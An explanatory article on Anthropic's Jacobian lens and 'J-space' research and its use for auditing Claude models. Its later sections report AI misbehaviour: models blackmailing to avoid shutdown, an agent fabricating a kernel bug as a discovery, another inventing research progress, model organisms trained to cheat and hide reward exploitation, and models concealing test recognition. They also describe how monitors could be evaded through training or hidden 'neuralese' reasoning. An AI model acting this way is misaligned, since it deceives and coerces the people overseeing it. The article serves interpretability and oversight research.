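When a model answers without writing out its reasoning, any intermediate results exist only in its activations. The logit lens can recover some of them by reading a middle layer as if it were the last, as it did for the equations that models solved over filler tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic present a more reliable method they developed, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They used it to find a small set of representations in Claude's middle layers that the model can name when asked and that also carry steps of its unwritten reasoning. They call this set the J-space and argue that it does much of what the workspace does in Baars's theory.

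Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they repeated some on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They number layers as percentages of the model's depth, so layer 38 is a little over a third of the way up.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A slight change to the residual stream at one layer and one position passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to its size, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes them. Each entry shows how much one number in the final stream changes per unit of change in one number in the earlier stream.

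A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency with the details of that prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a stronger representation of a spider makes "8" more likely, because the question is about legs. In a story about a frightened child, it might make "scream" more likely. Across many contexts, these particular effects mostly average out, and what remains is a tendency to say "spider", now or later. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

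J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same or a later position, and E stands for the average. This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h at that layer, the lens skips all the layers above it and uses the matrix instead:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm is the model's usual normalisation step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say.

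The logit lens uses the same formula without J_ℓ. It assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way as the final layer, which is roughly true near the top of the model but not lower down. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the J-lens read "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output from each layer, read "red" from layer 38 onwards, skipping the intermediate step. At most layers, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding intermediate concepts on all six sets of test prompts.

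The J-lens can name a concept only if its name is a single token, so "photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot". It also produces an unstructured list, so the words "spider", "legs" and "eight" show which concepts are present but not how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether they contain something the lens fails to read.

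The researchers also tried a lens for longer words, based on average activations just before each word would appear. Using this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

### What counts as the J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model say that token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could match any activation at all. The definition of the J-space therefore limits how many vectors may contribute. It consists of all the activations of the form

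h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

where the v are J-lens vectors and k is usually no more than 25. A real activation never fits this form exactly. Its J-space component is the closest sum of this kind, and whatever is left over lies outside the J-space.

If a residual stream had only two dimensions and the vocabulary had three tokens, whose vectors pointed in three directions, the J-space for k = 1 would consist of three rays from the origin. Any point between the rays would be outside the J-space, and its J-space component would be the nearest point on a ray. The J-space therefore shares its dimensions with everything else the model represents, rather than being a separate group of neurons or layers. Its boundary depends on k, which Gurnee and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, and more than one set of vectors may fit an activation about equally well.

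### Naming a concept and holding it

The method picks out directions that affect what the model says, so their effect on its answers is expected. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. After the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby".

Surprisingly little of the activation matters for such reports. The researchers built representations of concepts without the lens, by recording the model's activations just before it answered prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in these representations lay in the J-space. Yet swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 percent.

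The model can also hold something in the J-space while it writes about something else. In one test, it had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, at higher layers, "seven", though the model wrote neither. The model's control over the J-space is imperfect. When it was told not to think about a concept, the concept appeared there about as often as when it was merely mentioned. People told not to think of a white bear similarly tend to think of one. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task was better at keeping it out.

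### Turning a spider into an ant

To test whether unspoken concepts affect reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues went back to the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. They exchanged it for "ant" as follows:

c = V⁺h, then h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of V are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". Multiplying the activation h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it has 1 and 5 afterwards, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. Making this swap at every position changed the model's answer from "8" to "6".

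The same kind of swap, with a random replacement from the same category, redirected the answer on 54 percent of 50 two-step questions for Haiku 4.5 and on 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These results could be misleading if the spider vector already contained some of the answer "8", so that later layers only relayed it, in He and Wu's terms. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests the model still had to work out the answer from the concept.

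A calculation gives clearer evidence. For "(4+17)*2+7=", the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, Sonnet 4.5's top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63, it became 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number led to different answers because different steps remained. The model also seems to have represented the multiplication as "doubled", since changing this to "tripled" produced 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside the J-space, and someone reading the J-space would see only its result.

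### How much the rest of the activation contributes

A concept's representation extends well beyond its J-lens vector, and the rest might matter as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance. They then swapped the J-space part and the remainder separately in 90 two-step questions.

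| What they swapped | Answers that followed the new concept |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors alone | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The effect fell from 28 to 6 percent when the researchers blocked later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space, which suggests that the rest of the representation works mostly by causing those layers to do so. However, the block also kept the original concept in place at every layer, where it could have outweighed the new one. The 6 percent figure therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the representation has almost no influence of its own.

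### One concept for many questions

To test whether the J-space broadcasts its contents, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several questions. After they replaced France with China, the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's.

They tested 12 swaps on each of 16 types of question, with four types each about countries, months, animals and number words. At normal strength, the model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent. At double strength, it did so in 101 trials, or 53 percent. The normal-strength swaps succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials with countries, 34 of the 96 with months or animals, and none of the 48 with number words.

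Swaps usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may process number words outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers in a way that the J-lens vectors do not match. The results support a widely readable format for countries, but it is uncertain how far this extends to other concepts. Each trial also included only one question, so the trials show that different processes can use the same vector, but not that they do so at the same time. He and Wu's test came closer to testing simultaneous use, because three receivers had to use a single message in the same run.

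The model's weights provide separate evidence of broadcasting. In the workspace layers, which run from about layer 38 to layer 92, the next feed-forward block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. It amplifies the outputs of individual neurons no more than it does random directions.

About 1 percent of the attention heads in these layers also seem to specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a concept while the model read the user's message, then asked whether it had detected a thought. The model reported the concept in 54 percent of trials, but in only 9 percent after they switched off these heads. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate. On ordinary text, switching off the specialised heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of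 positions, compared with 2 percent for the other heads.

### What the model can do without it

In workspace theory, routine processing does not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same is true of Claude by giving it passages in Spanish and other languages and swapping the language represented in the J-space. When they replaced Spanish with French, Claude identified the Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

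The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, but the swap had little effect on the continuation or the search for a foreign sentence. Without an intervention, someone monitoring the J-space therefore can't tell whether the model is using the word.

In other cases, information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. Claude tracks the length of a line so that it can break the next one in the right place. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that raised counts in the forties to the sixties did not move the line break. When Claude was asked for the length, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

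Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that lets content into the J-space. They also cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and they suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a language model if it doesn't. It would then be true by definition that a model can still do automatic tasks without the J-space. The language and line-length experiments avoid this problem because they compare tasks that use the same information and whose demands were clear beforehand.

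### Suppressing the J-space

The researchers also removed most of the J-space's contents at once. They zeroed the activation along the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those might just have stopped the model from outputting the answer. A wider range of layers made the ablation heavier.

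In tests on 14 tasks, even heavy ablation had little effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment or grammar of a text, finding the odd one out, or extracting an answer from a passage. Accuracy fell most on two-step questions, to nearly zero under heavy ablation. Translation, summaries, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions also got much worse, and Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5.

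The trivia result fits poorly with the division between automatic and flexible tasks, because Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere list one-step recall as something the model can do without the J-space. Perhaps it matters that the model has to produce the answer to a trivia question but only recognise the answer to a multiple-choice one.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down intermediate results that it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This is consistent with the idea that long reasoning has to pass through text. It also means that a model with a more capable internal workspace could write down fewer of its intermediate results.

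With the J-space ablated, the model stayed fluent on ordinary text but missed some inferences from context. In one passage, the right continuation depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and the model gave a plausible but generic guess.

### Why the capacity figures differ

Gurnee and colleagues measured the capacity of the J-space in several ways, and their results range from one or two to 25 because the methods count different things.

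| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors active at a typical position and layer | About 25 |
| Share of the activation's variance that these vectors explain | Never more than 10% |
| Unrelated words present at once, counted over all workspace layers | About 6 |
| Unrelated words present at once in a single layer | 1 or 2 |

The researchers got the figure of 25 by adding J-lens vectors one at a time to reconstruct an activation, until another vector helped no more than a random direction would. But one idea can involve several vectors. After the model read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", so 25 active vectors may amount to only a few separate ideas.

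To count ideas more directly, the researchers showed the model lists of 80 words and checked which words appeared among the top 25 lens readings at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read appeared in at least one workspace layer at any time, and older ones dropped out as the list went on. A single layer held only one or two, so the model gained some capacity by storing different words at different depths.

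Lists of related words gave a very different result. When all the words came from a single category, nearly all 80, including ones the model had not yet reached, appeared in the J-space after it had read only a few. The model had apparently recognised the category and represented it through the words that belong to it, so the result does not mean that the J-space had stored 80 items. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animal words disappeared after a single colour word.

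The low share of variance measures how much of the activation the J-space accounts for, rather than how many things it holds. Most of the activation lies outside the J-space, and much of that seems to involve details such as the position of a heading or the loop variable in a program.

All these limits apply to one position at a time. Claude can use attention to retrieve what it computed at earlier positions, so it does not have to keep everything it may need in the current J-space, unlike people, who largely have to hold what they need in working memory.

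### Dehaene and Naccache's comparison with the brain

Anthropic showed a draft to Dehaene and Naccache before publication. In their commentary, they welcome the J-space as a testable version of their theory, especially because it emerged in training without anyone designing it. They also list several differences between the J-space and the brain. They proposed experiments, some of which Anthropic then ran and added to the paper. They were therefore partly collaborators as well as commentators, and they have an interest in the theory's success, but their objections led to tests that could have counted against it.

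They first objected that the draft did not demonstrate ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of content into the workspace. They suggested showing a model an image at different strengths. Gurnee and colleagues instead blended the initial vectors of two country names, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …":

blend = (1 − α)·B + α·A

In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from country B to country A as α rose from 0 to 1. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. When the blend was most ambiguous, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

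This resembles the two groups of trials that neuroscientists see when a stimulus is at the threshold. But activity outside the J-space also became all-or-none, though slightly later and less sharply. Janiak and colleagues had earlier found similar jumps in the middle layers of language models when they blended inputs. Sudden commitment to one interpretation may therefore be a general property of these layers rather than a sign of entry into a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache say that researchers have yet to fully demonstrate ignition.

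Capacity was another concern, since 25 active concepts would far exceed the human limit. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that the method inflated the number and that the J-space might hold a single "state of mind". The list experiments largely supported them. They also asked whether two tasks would interfere. Claude could keep citrus fruits and farm animals in the J-space at the same position without difficulty. When it had to think about citrus fruits and solve 3² − 2, the fruit and the computed answer rarely appeared at the same position. The answer reached the top of the lens readings in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when Claude did only the arithmetic. This interference is milder than what people experience when they make two decisions at once.

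In workspace theory, the brain's workspace has its own long-range neurons, but the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. Some recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint that the brain might use overlapping codes too.

They regard the lack of recurrence as a key difference, although successive layers can imitate a few rounds of a loop and each written token starts another pass. The model is inactive between passes, so it can't reproduce the spontaneous brain activity that sleep and anaesthesia disrupt.

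Two further experiments adapted tests that psychologists use with people and animals. In one, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the France vector from the early workspace layers barely affected its ability to name France. But when the model had to name a different country, removing the vector made it about five times as likely to say France anyway. The model seems to need this representation to hold back an obvious answer, an ability psychologists take as a sign of conscious control in people.

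The other experiment tested memory across a gap. The first word of each sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits the theory's claim that people need conscious access to link two events across a delay.

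### Other commentaries and open models

Anthropic published two more responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems. The other is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

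Independent tests are especially valuable here because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens and the prompts from its experiments, and the website Neuronpedia hosts the lens for open models. The code makes it easy to apply the lens to an open model, but showing that the J-space plays the same role there would also require the swaps and ablations.

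Some of the pattern had already appeared in other transformers. Gurnee and colleagues cite work that used the logit lens to find the unspoken entity in a two-step question, then altered that entity to change the answer. He and Wu's transplant in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, changed which entry in a register the model looked up. These experiments show that transformers outside Anthropic can use an intermediate concept in later steps, but not that such concepts belong to a small, privileged set that serves many different tasks.

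The researchers found the J-space in a version of Claude that had only learned to predict text, so it does not depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They don't know when it emerges during that first stage of training or how it changes with model size.

### Access and experience

Gurnee and colleagues limit their claim to the functional side of conscious access and take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. They note that experiments on a model's computations are irrelevant to theories that tie consciousness to biology or to the physical structure of the brain.

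In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, information needs only to enter the workspace to become conscious, so a machine could in principle be conscious. They believe that Claude meets their criterion of making information globally available and shows early signs of monitoring itself. For example, words such as "damn" appeared in the J-space after an instruction not to think about something. They still urge caution, because Claude has no body, keeps no lasting memory of its conversations and probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time. They expect the question of subjective experience to disappear once scientists understand how conscious information is processed. Someone who rejects that view could argue from the same findings that the theory is wrong, because Claude has a workspace but obviously has no experience.

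Claude's descriptions of its own experience depend partly on the J-space, but they do not settle whether it has any experience. Asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of feeling and sensation. When the researchers ablated the J-space in layers 38 to 54, it still wrote fluently but in a detached, mechanical way. Disturbances of the same size in other directions had little effect. Ablating the J-space also made the model's writing detached when it described another person's experience, such as opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about experience in general.

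## Auditing a model by reading its J-space

With the J-lens, an overseer can sometimes see how a model interprets a situation before it writes anything. Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and was no longer in pain. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the user's sentence. For a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". For an earlier version of the model, trained only to predict text, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses.

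The lens is more useful when a model doesn't state its assessment, as newer models often don't when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI figures for two versions of Claude. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6, so anyone counting only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

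### The blackmail scenario

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens while Sonnet 4.5 read the emails. Early on, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". During the emails about the affair, it showed "leverage" and "scandal", and during the shutdown announcement, "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model began writing, it showed words including "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

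They interpret this last list as the model considering coercion. But Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and the same words could appear in a model that had noticed the story was set up to elicit blackmail.

To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers picked 28 words and word fragments that refer to something artificial, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". All had appeared among the top 20 lens readings somewhere in the six versions of the prompt. They removed the matching directions from the workspace layers at every position and ran each version 30 times. The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent), up from none.

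In most of the ablated runs, the model still declined, typically because it considered blackmail wrong regardless of the consequences for itself. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, but mostly on other factors. The important result for evaluators is that a model with a perfect score had a tendency towards blackmail that appeared once it took the scenario to be real.

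Neel Nanda questions part of this inference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's invitation. Removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "test". Writing that it is being tested may itself change how the model behaves, so the ablation could have worked by suppressing that remark. Nanda still expects some effect from recognition itself, because the original runs without such a remark contained no blackmail either. At the ablated rate of 7 percent, about four of these roughly 52 runs would have included an attempt, so finding none supports his view, although the numbers are small.

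### Judgements that stay out of the text

Anthropic also used the lens on transcripts from its audits of models before release. In one, Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. A reader of the full transcript could have discovered the fabrication from the code edit, but the lens showed it slightly earlier and gave evidence that the model represented the bug as fake when it decided to add it.

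In another audit, an auditing agent invited Opus 4.5 to search for anything it liked, then returned invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. In the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading of the transcript, and he considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

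The lens can also show a conflict that doesn't affect what the model writes. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model still argued for that option in 88 percent of cases. When they started its reply with a factual error or a choice that was obviously wrong for someone else, it argued for the mistake only 3 percent of the time.

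### Models with planted goals

In audits of ordinary models, nobody knows for certain what the model was thinking, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

The first model was trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" among the top ten lens readings at the start of its reply. These words were common in the misaligned model's readings and almost absent from those of a comparison model without this training. Later safety training reduced the signal without removing it. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the problem, which fits with the model misbehaving mainly when coding.

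The words were already common after the model had read the documents, before any reinforcement learning. They may partly reflect what the model had read, so their frequency is a poor measure of how likely it is to cheat. Nanda is also unimpressed by this result because he suspects that such broad misalignment is easy to detect.

The second model believed that the systems that scored its answers had biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. It had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for any prompt in a comparison model without the planted goal, and the older logit lens did not show either word in the misaligned model.

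This result impressed Nanda more because finding the goal by other means had taken many researchers a long time. He cautions that narrow training may make a model represent the trained subject all the time, which could make planted goals easier to find than goals that develop on their own. The researchers in this test also knew which words to count.

### An automated investigator

People can't read word lists for every position in every transcript, so Anthropic also gave the lens to an auditing agent. The agent judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six transcripts, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for correctness and evidence. Other versions of the agent used a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in sentences, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into a large set of learned features.

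The agent did about as well with the lens as with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts. On a transcript about reward hacking, it scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder. In that transcript, the model had seen a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when a user asked for a random odd number. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered too ambiguous to establish that the model knew it had met a hidden goal.

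The lens also did worse on a transcript in which the model answered an English message in Russian, scoring 6.0 compared with 9.9. One claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The agent found no Russian words in the early lens readings and rejected the claim. But the answers treated as correct came from earlier work with the natural-language autoencoder, so any mistake in that work would count against the lens.

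### Measuring test recognition

An automated monitor needs a number rather than a word list. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score by taking the strength of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "guitar". Pushing Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from test recognition moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of tests. Rewriting test prompts to look like real requests lowered the score on all 11 sets they tried, though the drop was statistically significant on only eight.

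They also compared the score with the output of a natural-language autoencoder, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken test recognition. In a sample of flagged and unflagged positions, the score had an AUC of 0.853, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than an unflagged one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A score with this AUC could, for example, catch 60 percent of the flagged positions while raising false alarms on 10 percent of the rest. Across all 94,000 positions, that would mean roughly 120 correct alarms and 9,400 false ones.

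Donnelly and colleagues ran an independent check using labels that did not come from another interpretability tool. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to put the sign § in its final answer whenever it recognised a test, and to mention neither the sign nor the test in its reasoning. Whether the sign appeared depended strongly on whether the model believed it was being tested. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0 percent of answers. This rose to 94.3 percent when the model was told in the prompt that it was being tested, and fell to zero when it was told that it was not.

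They then tested whether the lens could predict the sign. They calculated the lens from the original model, so it contained no information about what the sign meant. They applied it before the sign appeared, and it worked best just before the model began to reason. One readout followed Anthropic's method, and another compared longer lists of words about testing and about real use.

| Prompts | AUC, Anthropic's readout | AUC, longer word lists |
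|---|---|---|
| Conversations with real users (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Prompts for studying test recognition (EvalAwareBench) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Prompts for studying test recognition (Triggers) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Anthropic's readout was close to chance on three of the four sets. The longer lists did better, but they were the best of 22 readouts, and picking the best afterwards tends to overstate performance. The result for reasoning problems is also hard to interpret, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Two other methods did no better. The best of ten linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) had a median of 0.661, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632.

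These results do not refute Anthropic's findings about Claude, because Qwen3.5-27B is a different model and its sign mostly responded to exam-style questions rather than suspicious requests. The sign also shows whether the model recognised a test at any point in its answer, including after the lens reading. But the lens wasn't reliable enough to detect test recognition in individual conversations, even though the model's reliance on conspicuous cues should have made this an easy case.

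### Training what the model would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 at a random turn in each of 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

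Haiku 4.5 wrote the reflective answers itself, and its context included 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to write these answers without them. The training did not reward or penalise anything the model had done in the task.

During testing, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise a session in which an agent had failed to find a bug and made one up. In the other, it played roles such as a medical consultant with hidden instructions to mislead users. A language model scored the tested model's dishonesty from 0 to 1.

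After training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens. To see whether they mattered, the researchers removed 176 directions for such words in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Dishonesty score | Fabricated bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
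| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the fabricated-bug test, the ablation undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, so the new honesty depended largely on these directions. The other test is less clear because the ablation made both models more dishonest and narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in that test must have come through other concepts or through changes that the lens doesn't show.

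### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model. One reason is that a plan may not show up clearly if its central idea has no single-token name. Whether an idea has one depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen 3.6 27B has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda and two collaborators found that tokens for "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from these tokens made it miss some of the puns. The lens might not reveal this idea in a model with an English vocabulary, which has no single token for it.

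Nanda's team reproduced several of Anthropic's other findings in the same model, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the team could not confirm that the lens had found a separate step.

The lens may also miss automatic behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does. The lens can also miss what happens in the early layers, where its readings are noisy. Even in the workspace layers, the researchers can't make sense of some word lists, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

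Even word lists that make sense can be misleading. "Fictional", one of the two words in Anthropic's score for test recognition, also appears when Claude plays a character at a user's request, so a monitor based on that word could flag ordinary role-play as a sign that Claude suspects a test. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which applies the lens to models told to deceive, cautions against treating its readings as direct measures of belief or intention. Nanda also expects many false positives and would use the lens early in an investigation to find hypotheses to check with other methods.

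Training could make the readings less trustworthy. If a developer penalised a model whenever "fraud" appeared in its J-space, the model might learn to represent deception in a form the lens doesn't read, much as OpenAI's model learned to cheat without writing about it. Even training that never uses the lens can change what it shows. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) found that safety training can make small models refuse harmful requests while the lens stops showing that they recognise the requests as harmful. Developers who rely on the lens therefore need to keep its readings out of the training reward and check that it still works after each round of training.

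## Looped models, which reason longer before writing

An ordinary transformer can send a result from its top layers back to the bottom only by writing it down, so long reasoning has to appear in the text. Some newer models can send back a vector instead of a word, which lets them take more steps that build on each other before writing each token. This could make oversight harder, because the text may reveal less and tools such as the J-lens, which Anthropic designed for a model that runs each layer once per token, may no longer work as expected.

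### Two ways around the written token

In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input, in place of a token. The bottom layer then receives thousands of numbers instead of the roughly 17 bits a token can carry. The model still reasons in steps, but the steps are vectors that nobody can read as text. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

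A looped model applies the same layers several times before it writes a token. Ouro, which ByteDance released in 2025, loops its whole stack. The version with 2.6 billion parameters has 48 layers and runs them four times, so each token passes through 48 × 4 = 192 layers. Huginn, also from 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and loops only its middle. Two layers run once at the start, a core of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more run once at the end. In general, the effective depth is

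L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

where T is the number of loops. With 16 loops, Huginn's eight layers have an effective depth of 4 + 16 × 4 = 68. Ouro always ran four loops in training, while Huginn's developers varied the number so that users could choose it later.

In the earlier problem of squaring a number 20 times, a 48-layer model could do at most six squarings in a forward pass, so it had to write down at least three intermediate numbers. Running the same layers four times would allow 24 squarings, so the model could in principle finish without writing down any intermediate numbers.

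A fixed number of loops limits how much the model can compute between tokens, whereas Coconut's hidden reasoning grows with every vector it feeds back. But a memory-saving option for models like Huginn may remove this limit. Normally, each position in the text stores separate data for every layer and loop, and later positions read only the data from the matching depth. If the loops share storage, a new position in its first loop can read what an earlier position stored in its last loop. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that opaque serial depth, the longest computation between readable steps, could then grow with the length of the text, even if the text were only filler.

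### What the extra depth buys

Looping saves memory. Ouro stores the weights of only 48 layers, while an ordinary model of the same depth would store 192. Looping doesn't save computation, because every loop runs all the layers again. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, describes the hoped-for result as a model with 100 layers, looped twice, that reasons nearly as well as one with 200 layers but is cheaper to deploy.

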